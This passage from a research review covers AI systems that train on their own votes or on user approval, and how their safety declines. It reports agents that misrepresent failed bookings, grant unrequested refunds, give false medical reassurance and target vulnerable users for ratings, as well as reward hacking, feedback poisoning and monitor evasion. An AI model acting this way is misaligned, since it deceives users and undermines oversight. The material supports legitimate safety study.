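A small training set can be safe even when its labels are bad. He et al. trained a model on the 32 problems they had selected because the majority answers were mostly wrong. After 100 updates, none of the labels was right, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. But a system that learns continuously from its users keeps receiving new questions, so in this respect its training data resembles the large sets that led to collapse.

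### Wrong votes that cancel out

The arithmetic at the start of this section treats each question separately, but every question changes the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this is why training on votes often works almost as well as training on known answers. The training program adds together each question's push on the weights. When an update of Qwen3 models used 64 to 128 questions, less than 0.4% of the change in the model's answer to a question came from that question's own push, and the rest came from the other questions.

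Wrong labels therefore do serious damage only if many of them push in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times a single push if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by comparing the direction of each reward's update with the direction that known answers would give. In this comparison, 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite, though sampling error can raise estimates slightly above 1.

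| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Known answers, some reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Known answers, more reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty, as in Intuitor | not defined | 0.90 |

Reversing a fifth of the rewards at random did not change the direction of the update. But reversing the same share by a rule that took rewards from the longest correct answers and gave them to the shortest wrong ones nearly ruined it. The errors of majority voting resembled random reversals. Self-certainty did worse because it favours confident answers on every question, so its errors share a common direction.

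The same effect lets a model correct wrong answers that won the vote. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and Wilson and colleagues estimated that the combined update would make right answers more likely on 82% of them. They then trained this model for 20 updates of 256 questions each. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which they did not train on, 66 had a wrong majority before training, and 13 of those had a right majority afterward.

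This is good evidence that not every wrong vote teaches a wrong answer, but much weaker evidence that training on votes is safe in the long run. Training on known answers raised the share of MATH-500 problems with a right majority from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it only to 77.2%. The runs were also far shorter than the 400 to 600 updates that preceded collapse on DAPO, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than random ones would. Answering 0 to every question is a shared error, which does not cancel. The two sets of results are consistent if a model's mistakes start out scattered and become more alike as training continues, but nobody has yet used these measurements to follow a single run from one state to the other.

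### Model collapse from generated data

Researchers also use the term "model collapse" for a problem that can arise without any reward, when developers train each new model on text or images that the previous one produced. Each model learns from a limited sample of the previous one's output, so rare material disappears first, and small errors can build up. For example, if an unusual phrase has a 1% chance of appearing in each of 100 documents, it is missing from all of them 37% of the time, and a model that learns only from those documents cannot recover it.

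In that process the model imitates whatever data it receives, whereas in training on a self-computed score it searches for outputs that score well. It can therefore end up writing something it would hardly ever have written before, such as 0 as the answer to a question about sugar. Both processes reduce variety, but Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far findings about the first apply to the second. The remedies also differ in part, because keeping human-made data in the mix can preserve rare material but does not stop a reward for agreement from favouring uniform answers.

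### Proposed repairs

The simplest repair is to stop training in time. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used the known answers to choose a stopping point. The model at that point was close to its best on all the other tests. This method needs few problems with known answers, but it relies on an external check and ends the learning. A system meant to keep adapting would need new questions with known answers as conditions changed.

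Training on easier problems can postpone reward hacking. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model only on the third of DAPO problems where its samples agreed most, it completed three passes without reward hacking and nearly matched training on the full set with known answers. However, agreement does not reveal population-majority bias, so the selection can still include problems the model confidently gets wrong, and the model gets no practice on the hardest ones. Shafayat and colleagues also stabilised training by taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model, but Wilson and colleagues found that such labels delivered far less of the useful update than labels from the current model.

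Several methods try to improve the vote itself. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCOPE, which gives more weight to answers when the model is more confident in the reasoning steps behind them. In the paper's illustration, a wrong answer has three of eight votes and the right one has two, but the right one wins because the model is more confident in its solutions. SCOPE also assigns different labels to different groups of samples to keep some variety. Qwen3-8B averaged 62.2% on four mathematics tests with SCOPE, compared with 58.2% with TTRL. But in the later comparison by Lu and colleagues, SCOPE averaged slightly less than TTRL on two of three models. Because its weights come from the model's own confidence, SCOPE also gives more weight to wrong answers when the model is confident in them.

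Lu and colleagues proposed Selective Internal Feedback, which ranks the tokens of each answer from most to least confident and compares answers at several places in this ranking. An answer earns a reward only if it wins enough of these comparisons against at least three quarters of the other eligible answers. On 12 mathematics and science tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.2% at the end of training with this method, compared with 34.5% for the best version trained with Intuitor and 36.1% for training with known answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 26.2%, below the 27.1% it reached with TTRL. The method makes it harder for an answer to win through a few very confident tokens, but it still rewards confidence without checking whether the answer is right.

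Wang and colleagues developed a method from their analysis of voting errors, but it deals only with sampling variation. It trains the model on pairs of answers, one from the majority and one from outside it. When the votes are scattered, it gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the intended order, which makes the update more cautious. It equalled or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. But when a wrong answer gets 95% of the votes, the method treats that majority as reliable and does not make the update more cautious.

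Yang and colleagues describe another safeguard, TTRL-Guard, that intervenes before a wrong majority answer becomes entrenched. They conclude that such safeguards make the model less likely to confirm its own mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's answers.

Only outside information can reliably correct a wrong majority. A program that runs code or checks a proof does not become less accurate as the model changes, so He and colleagues consider external rewards the more promising way to keep improving a model. Jin and colleagues likewise recommend using confidence scores only early in training and putting effort into building tests. But a test can catch only the errors it covers, and for many tasks, such as giving advice or summarising a disputed subject, no program can check the result.

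## Do harmful outputs increase when a model trains on its own judgement?

Harmful outputs increased in most of the experiments that measured them, by between a few and nearly 30 percentage points. This happened both in systems that changed their weights and in systems that only stored notes for later use. A few studies found little or no increase, and the effect of self-evaluation is hard to separate from the effect of further training in general.

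### Why refusals can wear away

During post-training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the model then trains on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches its own most common answer to the problem. Refusing a problem brings no reward and attempting it often does, so training favours doing whatever the prompt asks. The training includes no harmful requests, so the model is never rewarded for refusing one. Because the same weights produce its responses to both kinds of prompt, an update that makes the model more likely to attempt a problem may also make it more likely to comply with a harmful request.

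A toy formula shows how large the effect could be. Let the chance of refusing a harmful request be

P(refusal) = σ(c − h),

where c is the model's caution, h is its general readiness to carry out instructions, and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. With c = 6 and h = 2, the model refuses 98% of harmful requests. If training on mathematics raises h to 5 and leaves c alone, it refuses only 73%, and its mathematics score gives no hint of the loss. A real model has no single weight for caution or readiness, so only experiments can establish how much a given kind of training weakens refusals.

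### Safety tests before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They looked for it in four parts of a system: the model's weights, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the sequence of steps the system follows).

To study changes to the weights, they tested four models with 7 or 14 billion parameters before and after training with Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself programming problems and Python checks the answers. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on HarmBench (400 harmful requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000). The last column gives the percentage of RedCode-Gen's 160 requests for malicious software that the two coding models refused.

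| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety got worse in all 14 comparisons. Most of the losses were between 3 and 12 points, but the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the malware requests to refusing one. Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually.

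The problems and solutions that the model had generated contained nothing explicitly harmful, so it had not simply learned from bad examples. Shao and colleagues then took the correct solutions from the 7-billion-parameter coding model's self-training and fine-tuned the original model on them. Fine-tuning lowered its safe rate on HarmBench from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas the reinforcement learning that produced the solutions had lowered it only to 63.5%.

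One objection is that these models had little safety training to lose. They also had limited ability, and a weak model can pass a safety test because its answer is too muddled to help anyone. If training makes its answers clearer, more of them will count as harmful even if the model refuses just as often. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) largely answers both points by training three small instruction-tuned models that nearly always refused harmful requests at the start, and counting refusals on 520 requests. The table shows the results after 500 steps of EVOL-RL, a label-free method based on majority selection.

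| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

The Qwen model failed to refuse about five of the requests before training and about 157 afterwards. Absolute Zero had a similar effect on all three models. Most of the drop in the refusal rate came in the first 200 steps, and the rate then levelled off at around 70% to 75%.

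### A computer-use agent that lost its caution

SEAgent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and trains on tasks that become harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety test for such agents. The share of cases in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. That share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to trick visitors, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Each category has only about 14 cases on average, so the figures for individual categories are unreliable.

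In one case, the agent became less cautious after self-training. A user wanted to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, while the self-trained one opened an image editor, added text and saved the file. A phishing case is more ambiguous, because the original agent avoided the danger only by failing at the task. The browser marked the page as "Not secure", and the original agent clicked on the text box, got stuck and gave up. The self-trained agent was able to continue and clicked through.

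Part of the rise in unsafe completions therefore reflects greater skill. Across five applications, training had raised SEAgent's success rates on ordinary tasks from 4–23% to 23–42%. The harm to the person whose computer the agent is using is the same whether the agent has lost a refusal or gained a skill, but the remedies differ. Developers would need to restore the refusals it has lost, and to teach it caution it never had about harmful tasks it can newly complete.

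### Stored lessons can weaken refusals too

A system can start refusing fewer requests without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through 50 software problems three times and write down the strategies that helped. The agent was based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model. Its success rate on those problems rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave the model the malware requests, with and without the stored strategies in its prompt.

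| | Without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |

On the remaining quarter of the requests, the model with lessons neither refused nor produced something that counted as a successful attack.

The prompt with the lessons was also longer and encouraged the model to learn from earlier successes, so the lessons themselves may not explain the whole drop. The way a system presents a request clearly affects how often the model refuses. Before any learning, Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of the same malware requests in one of Shao and colleagues' set-ups and 36.3% in another. But that 10-point gap is far smaller than the 45-point drop.

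*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline in safety among agents that stored experience from only harmless tasks in a simulated household. Attacks on the agents began succeeding more often early in the process, and none of the agents returned to its original level of safety. Safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

### Good ratings against the user's needs

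An agent can also learn from stored experience to pursue a good score at the user's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which an agent sees a record of earlier actions and their ratings, then answers a new user. In the record for a medical case, reassurance had a 99% success rate, while advice to go straight to an emergency room had a 1% rate because earlier patients had complained about false alarms. The new user had been shot in the chest. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest, water and steady breathing, citing the historical scores. In a customer-service case, a user asked only about the exchange policy, and the agent refunded the user's latest order.

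The table shows how many of the ten cases in each field ended in an unsafe or inappropriate choice, according to an automated judge.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
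| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Without the record, none of the models made an unsafe choice. Human judges reached almost the same totals as the automated judge. The models did best in finance, where several requests were plainly illegal. Claude 4 Sonnet told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services, explaining that safety had to override the satisfaction scores.

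These totals don't show how often the problem would arise in practice. Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand to make the wrong action look successful. They also told the agents that an interaction succeeded only if the user's satisfaction score reached 90, so the agents were partly following instructions.

In a further experiment, the record built up by itself as an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds. The researchers gave the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a reliable way to earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. A developer who tested it only during the first 50 rounds would have missed this.

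### Tools and workflows

When an agent saves a tool that contains a mistake, it can repeat the mistake each time it reuses the tool. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, in which a tool written for the first task could be dangerous in the second. One agent wrote a function to check whether a web address belonged to example.com, but the function looked only at the end of the name and so accepted malicious_example.com. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The experiment shows that agents reuse unsafe tools, but it doesn't show that reuse makes agents less safe, because it had no comparison group that started each task afresh. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent succeeds by unsafe means and saves the method as a skill.

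The workflow experiment involved a form of self-evaluation. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the steps that Qwen2.5-72B followed on programming problems. In the resulting workflow, the model wrote three solutions and chose the most consistent one. Accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On the malware requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

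One request was for a program that takes orders from a remote server and sends spam. Two of the three solutions only printed a message that they had contacted the server, while the third actually connected to it. The model chose the third because it matched the request best. Choosing the most complete answer is sensible for ordinary programming, but it leads the model to pick the most harmful answer when the request is harmful.

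### Did the learning cause the failure?

An agent that leaks private information after learning might have leaked it anyway. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of learning by running each test on two agents, one that had learned from earlier tasks and one that had not. The agents work as personal assistants with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and other data about a fictional person. They can change their standing instructions, their handling of memory or their tools, but not their weights. During the learning tasks they receive feedback on whether they completed the work but not on whether they did so safely, so their figure of merit excludes safety.

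In the main result, the learning agents completed 47.2% of 720 later tasks, compared with 35.7% for agents that did not learn. The learning agents failed on safety in 316 of the tasks (43.9%), while the non-learning agents never did. One learning agent, for example, wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if that option was turned on. The safety failure rate was 60.8% for Kimi K2.5, 40.8% for Grok 4.3 and 30.0% for GPT 5.6 Luna. It was higher when agents changed their tools (55.8%) than when they changed their instructions (38.8%) or their memory (37.1%).

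The zero is misleading on its own because Das and colleagues rewrote each task up to five times, searching for versions that the non-learning agent would pass and the learning agent would fail. A fairer comparison covers all 3,435 versions they tried. The learning agents failed 1,105 of them (32%), and the non-learning agents failed 833 (24%). Both failed on 591, only the learning agent on 514, and only the non-learning agent on 242.

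Learning therefore added about 8 points to a failure rate that was already high. Even this increase may overstate the effect on ordinary tasks, because the search was designed to find this difference. The paired runs are still good evidence that learning can cause such failures. They don't show which saved change was responsible, because the agents in a pair differ in everything that one of them has learned.

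### Studies in which safety held

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out when reinforcement learning should leave safety unchanged. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways, each with a success rate g and a safety rate s. As in the earlier formula for the best possible update, training multiplies the probability of each way by w = e^(g/β) and rescales. The safety rate then changes by

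Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where E[w] is the average of w, and Cov(s, w) is the covariance, which is negative if the safer ways succeed less often and zero if safety and success are unrelated.

Suppose an agent has to free some disk space. With probability 0.6 it asks before deleting anything, which is always safe but succeeds only half the time because the user may not reply. With probability 0.4 it deletes files at once, which always succeeds but is safe only half the time. Its safety rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. With β = 0.5, training raises the probability of deleting at once to 0.64, and the safety rate falls to 68%. If both methods succeeded equally often, the safety rate would stay at 80%.

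The formula treats every prompt separately. If a harmful request never appears in training, no response to it is rewarded, so the formula predicts no change in how the model answers it. But in a real model, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, as Wilson and colleagues showed for mathematics questions. The condition is therefore useful for tasks that the system trains on, but it cannot guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests outside those tasks.

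Cho and colleagues also tested models trained on mathematics or programming with rewards for correct answers or working code. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the average rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points. In two models that had learned by imitating worked solutions, it rose by 24.75 points. Some results differed from these averages, including those for the largest set (1,000 prompts).

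| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | reinforcement, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | reinforcement, programming | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | reinforcement, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reinforcement, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
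| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reinforcement, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement came from a mathematical model that was very unsafe to begin with. The other four reinforcement-trained models became slightly more harmful on this set, and the increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is well outside the sampling error. These results are closer to Shao and colleagues' than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both papers, reinforcement learning with checked answers mostly lowered safety by a few points, and imitation lowered it much more.

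A direct test of self-evaluation also found little increase in harmful outputs. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters on majority votes among the models' own answers to mathematics questions. They measured harmful responses to three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The rate of harmful responses changed by between −6 and +2 points in 14 of the 15 comparisons and fell by 30 points in the other. The researchers also found that test-time training can strengthen whichever tendency a model already has, safe or unsafe.

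It is unclear why Liu and colleagues found losses of about 25 points and Khattar and colleagues found almost none. Khattar and colleagues trained for half as many steps on a small set of competition questions, and training on a small set tends to stop changing a model early. They also tested jailbreaks instead of plain requests, and some of their models already complied with most of the jailbreaks in one test set.

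A better experiment would train two copies of one model on the same questions for the same number of steps, rewarding one copy for matching the majority vote and the other for matching known answers, and then compare their refusals. The existing comparisons change several things at once. They support the claim that rewarding only task success can weaken safety, but not the claim that a self-computed reward is worse than an external one. The experiments on weights also used mostly small open models, so they provide little evidence of how much safety a leading model would lose.

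### How this differs from emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure code led to misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas, which they called emergent misalignment. Shao and colleagues distinguish this from misevolution, in which a system learns from experience it generates while doing ordinary work and loses safety as a side effect. Emergent misalignment instead comes from training on flawed examples that researchers chose deliberately.

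The models in most of the self-training experiments became less likely to refuse harmful requests, which leads to harm only when someone makes such a request. Emergent misalignment is a wider change in disposition that can affect conversations unrelated to the training.

Suppose a coding system rewards itself for programs that pass its tests, but the tests don't check security. Some insecure programs would earn the full reward, and the system would gradually train itself on insecure code like the code Betley and colleagues selected on purpose. Shao and colleagues found no explicitly harmful content in Absolute Zero's training data, but a program can be insecure without looking harmful. Their experiments do not test whether self-training has this effect.

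### Attempts to restore safety

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each kind of misevolution. For the weights, they further trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples of safe responses. For memory, they told the agent to treat its records as reference material and decide for itself. For the workflow, they told the model to avoid unsafe solutions when choosing among the three. All figures in the table are percentages.

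| Part that changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Coding memory | malware requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Record of ratings | unsafe choices | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Workflow | malware requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

Further safety training recovered about 70% of what the model had lost, while the added instructions recovered about a quarter. The instruction about memory did not reduce the agent's success on ordinary coding problems. An instruction worked better when agents had to judge internet software containing hidden malicious code. Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of it by default and 69.0% when told to check for safety.

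Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss instead of repairing it. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features and found the 1.2% to 1.8% of features that contributed most to refusals. Setting these to zero in the Llama model cut its refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, whereas setting random features to zero had no consistent effect. During self-training, they penalised any change in how strongly the refusal features responded to a set of reference prompts. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as without the penalty. Refusals also stayed above 95% in a larger, 9-billion-parameter model in runs of up to 5,000 steps.

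Adding a reward from a separate safety model was less effective and reduced the gains in ability. But a strong penalty on the refusal features made models refuse harmless requests too. Liu and colleagues kept such refusals below 18%, which could still mean refusing one harmless request in six. They also give two values, 0.1 and 0.8, for the strength of the penalty in their main experiments, so other researchers would need to find out which one produces these results.

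For agents that learn without changing their weights, Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and looks for risks the agent has noticed but not resolved. In a test on Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the unsafe step is inside a tool the agent wrote weeks earlier.

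## What happens when users' approval becomes the figure of merit?

When developers score a system by its users' approval, the system learns to win approval. This often makes the system more useful, but can also lead it to flatter users or hide bad news from them. In the experiments with stored ratings, agents gave unreasonable refunds and false reassurance because such replies had earned high scores. Several companies have used similar signals to train their products.

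### How a reaction becomes a score

The score can come from a rating, a click or continued use of the product. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which reports experiments on Pinterest, counts saves, downloads and time spent. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal was whether the user wrote again within ten minutes.

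Most replies get no explicit reaction, so developers may train a second model to predict one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this for the heart emojis that users of Meta's AI assistant put on about 0.1% of its replies. They collected a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate

P[Love] = P(heart | conversation, reply).

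The loss for each example is −ln P[Love] if the user gave a heart and −ln(1 − P[Love]) if not. A prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 if the user gave a heart and 0.11 if not. The trained reward model can score replies that no user has seen, and these scores become part of the assistant's reward.

Users' approval counts as human supervision, but nobody checks whether users were right to approve of a reply. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

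### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to the Wikipedia article *Tay (chatbot)*, the company suspended Tay within 16 hours because it was posting racist and otherwise offensive messages. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), and a spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

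Anyone who wrote "repeat after me" to Tay could make it post whatever words they chose. According to a report by The Verge, archived in the AI Incident Database, this explained many of the nastiest of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets. But Tay also gave some offensive replies without such a prompt. In an otherwise unremarkable conversation that Zeus News reproduces, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay brought up Adolf Hitler in its answer.

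Microsoft had also designed Tay to learn from its conversations. Walker (2016) quotes a Tay developer saying it would get smarter the more people talked to it. The *Case studies page* of an attack catalogue by Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE states that Tay used its chats as training data and that users deliberately poisoned them. But an offensive reply that nobody dictated could have come from Tay's original training data, so the tweets alone do not show how much it learned in those hours.

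There is also no sign that Tay scored its replies by approval. The case is relevant because users influenced what Tay learned, and nobody checked the material before it could affect what Tay said in public. A system that learns from ratings is open to a similar attack. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can introduce false information into a model's answers to all users.

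### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented numbers shows how the main reward can lose influence even if it stays the same.

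| Reply | Main reward | Reward from ratings | Combined, weighted 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The candid reply wins on the main reward alone. Once ratings have more than a third of the weight, the flattering reply wins.

The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

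OpenAI's tests before release generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that the training had rewarded.

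On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This was supervised retraining, not continuous learning. OpenAI's staff chose the rewards, ran a new round of post-training, tested the result and decided to release it. They could also go back to the earlier version.

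### Goblins

A harmless case shows how a rewarded habit can spread beyond the setting in which it earned the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. It traces the habit to the training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, where the reward came from OpenAI, not from users' votes. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures higher than other answers to the same problem.

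The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. OpenAI then found many examples containing the creatures in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, so training data could pass a habit from one model to another.

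OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor did. These models came from separate, supervised training runs, so the habit spread from one version to the next rather than through learning in use. A growing tendency to agree with people would be harder to measure than use of the word "goblin", which is easy to count.

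### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the problem under controlled conditions. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round they collected conversations with the latest version, then trained it towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones.

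| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for a harmful desire, such as drug use or violence | to encourage the desire |
| Booking | not mentioning that a booking had failed | to lie that it had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | a good experience after a risky choice | to leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
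| Politics | agreement | to agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this training.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback of this kind. The researchers then divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who approved of harmful replies, and a larger group who did not. The model could read a short background on each user. One described a man who wanted to stop smoking and tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice.

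A numerical example shows why training favours this. Suppose ordinary users approve of 90% of honest replies and 10% of harmful ones, while gameable users approve of 20% of honest replies and 90% of harmful ones.

| Behaviour, with 2% of users gameable | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 88.6% |
| Harmful to everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 90.0% |

Targeting the vulnerable users gives the highest score, but the gain is only 1.4 points, which a developer could easily mistake for an ordinary improvement. In a large product, 2% of users is also a lot of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, 2% of which is 10 million.

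The safeguards helped only in part. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

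Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored the same on them as the original. Adding safety examples improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so a monitor looking for openly bad intentions would have found few.

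The main limitation is that the researchers built these preferences into the simulated users, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because risky choices in it lead to good experiences. No direct replication with real users seems to have appeared by late 2026, and one would be costly and ethically difficult. The closest evidence comes from Meta's products.

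### Milder versions in real products

Hearts looked like a reasonable figure of merit before Han and colleagues trained on them. Among new users, giving hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant with different weights on P[Love], alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

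| Weight on P[Love] | Rate of hearts | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million replies. People tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight began to say goodbye needlessly, sometimes in every turn, which is consistent with Goodhart's law. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

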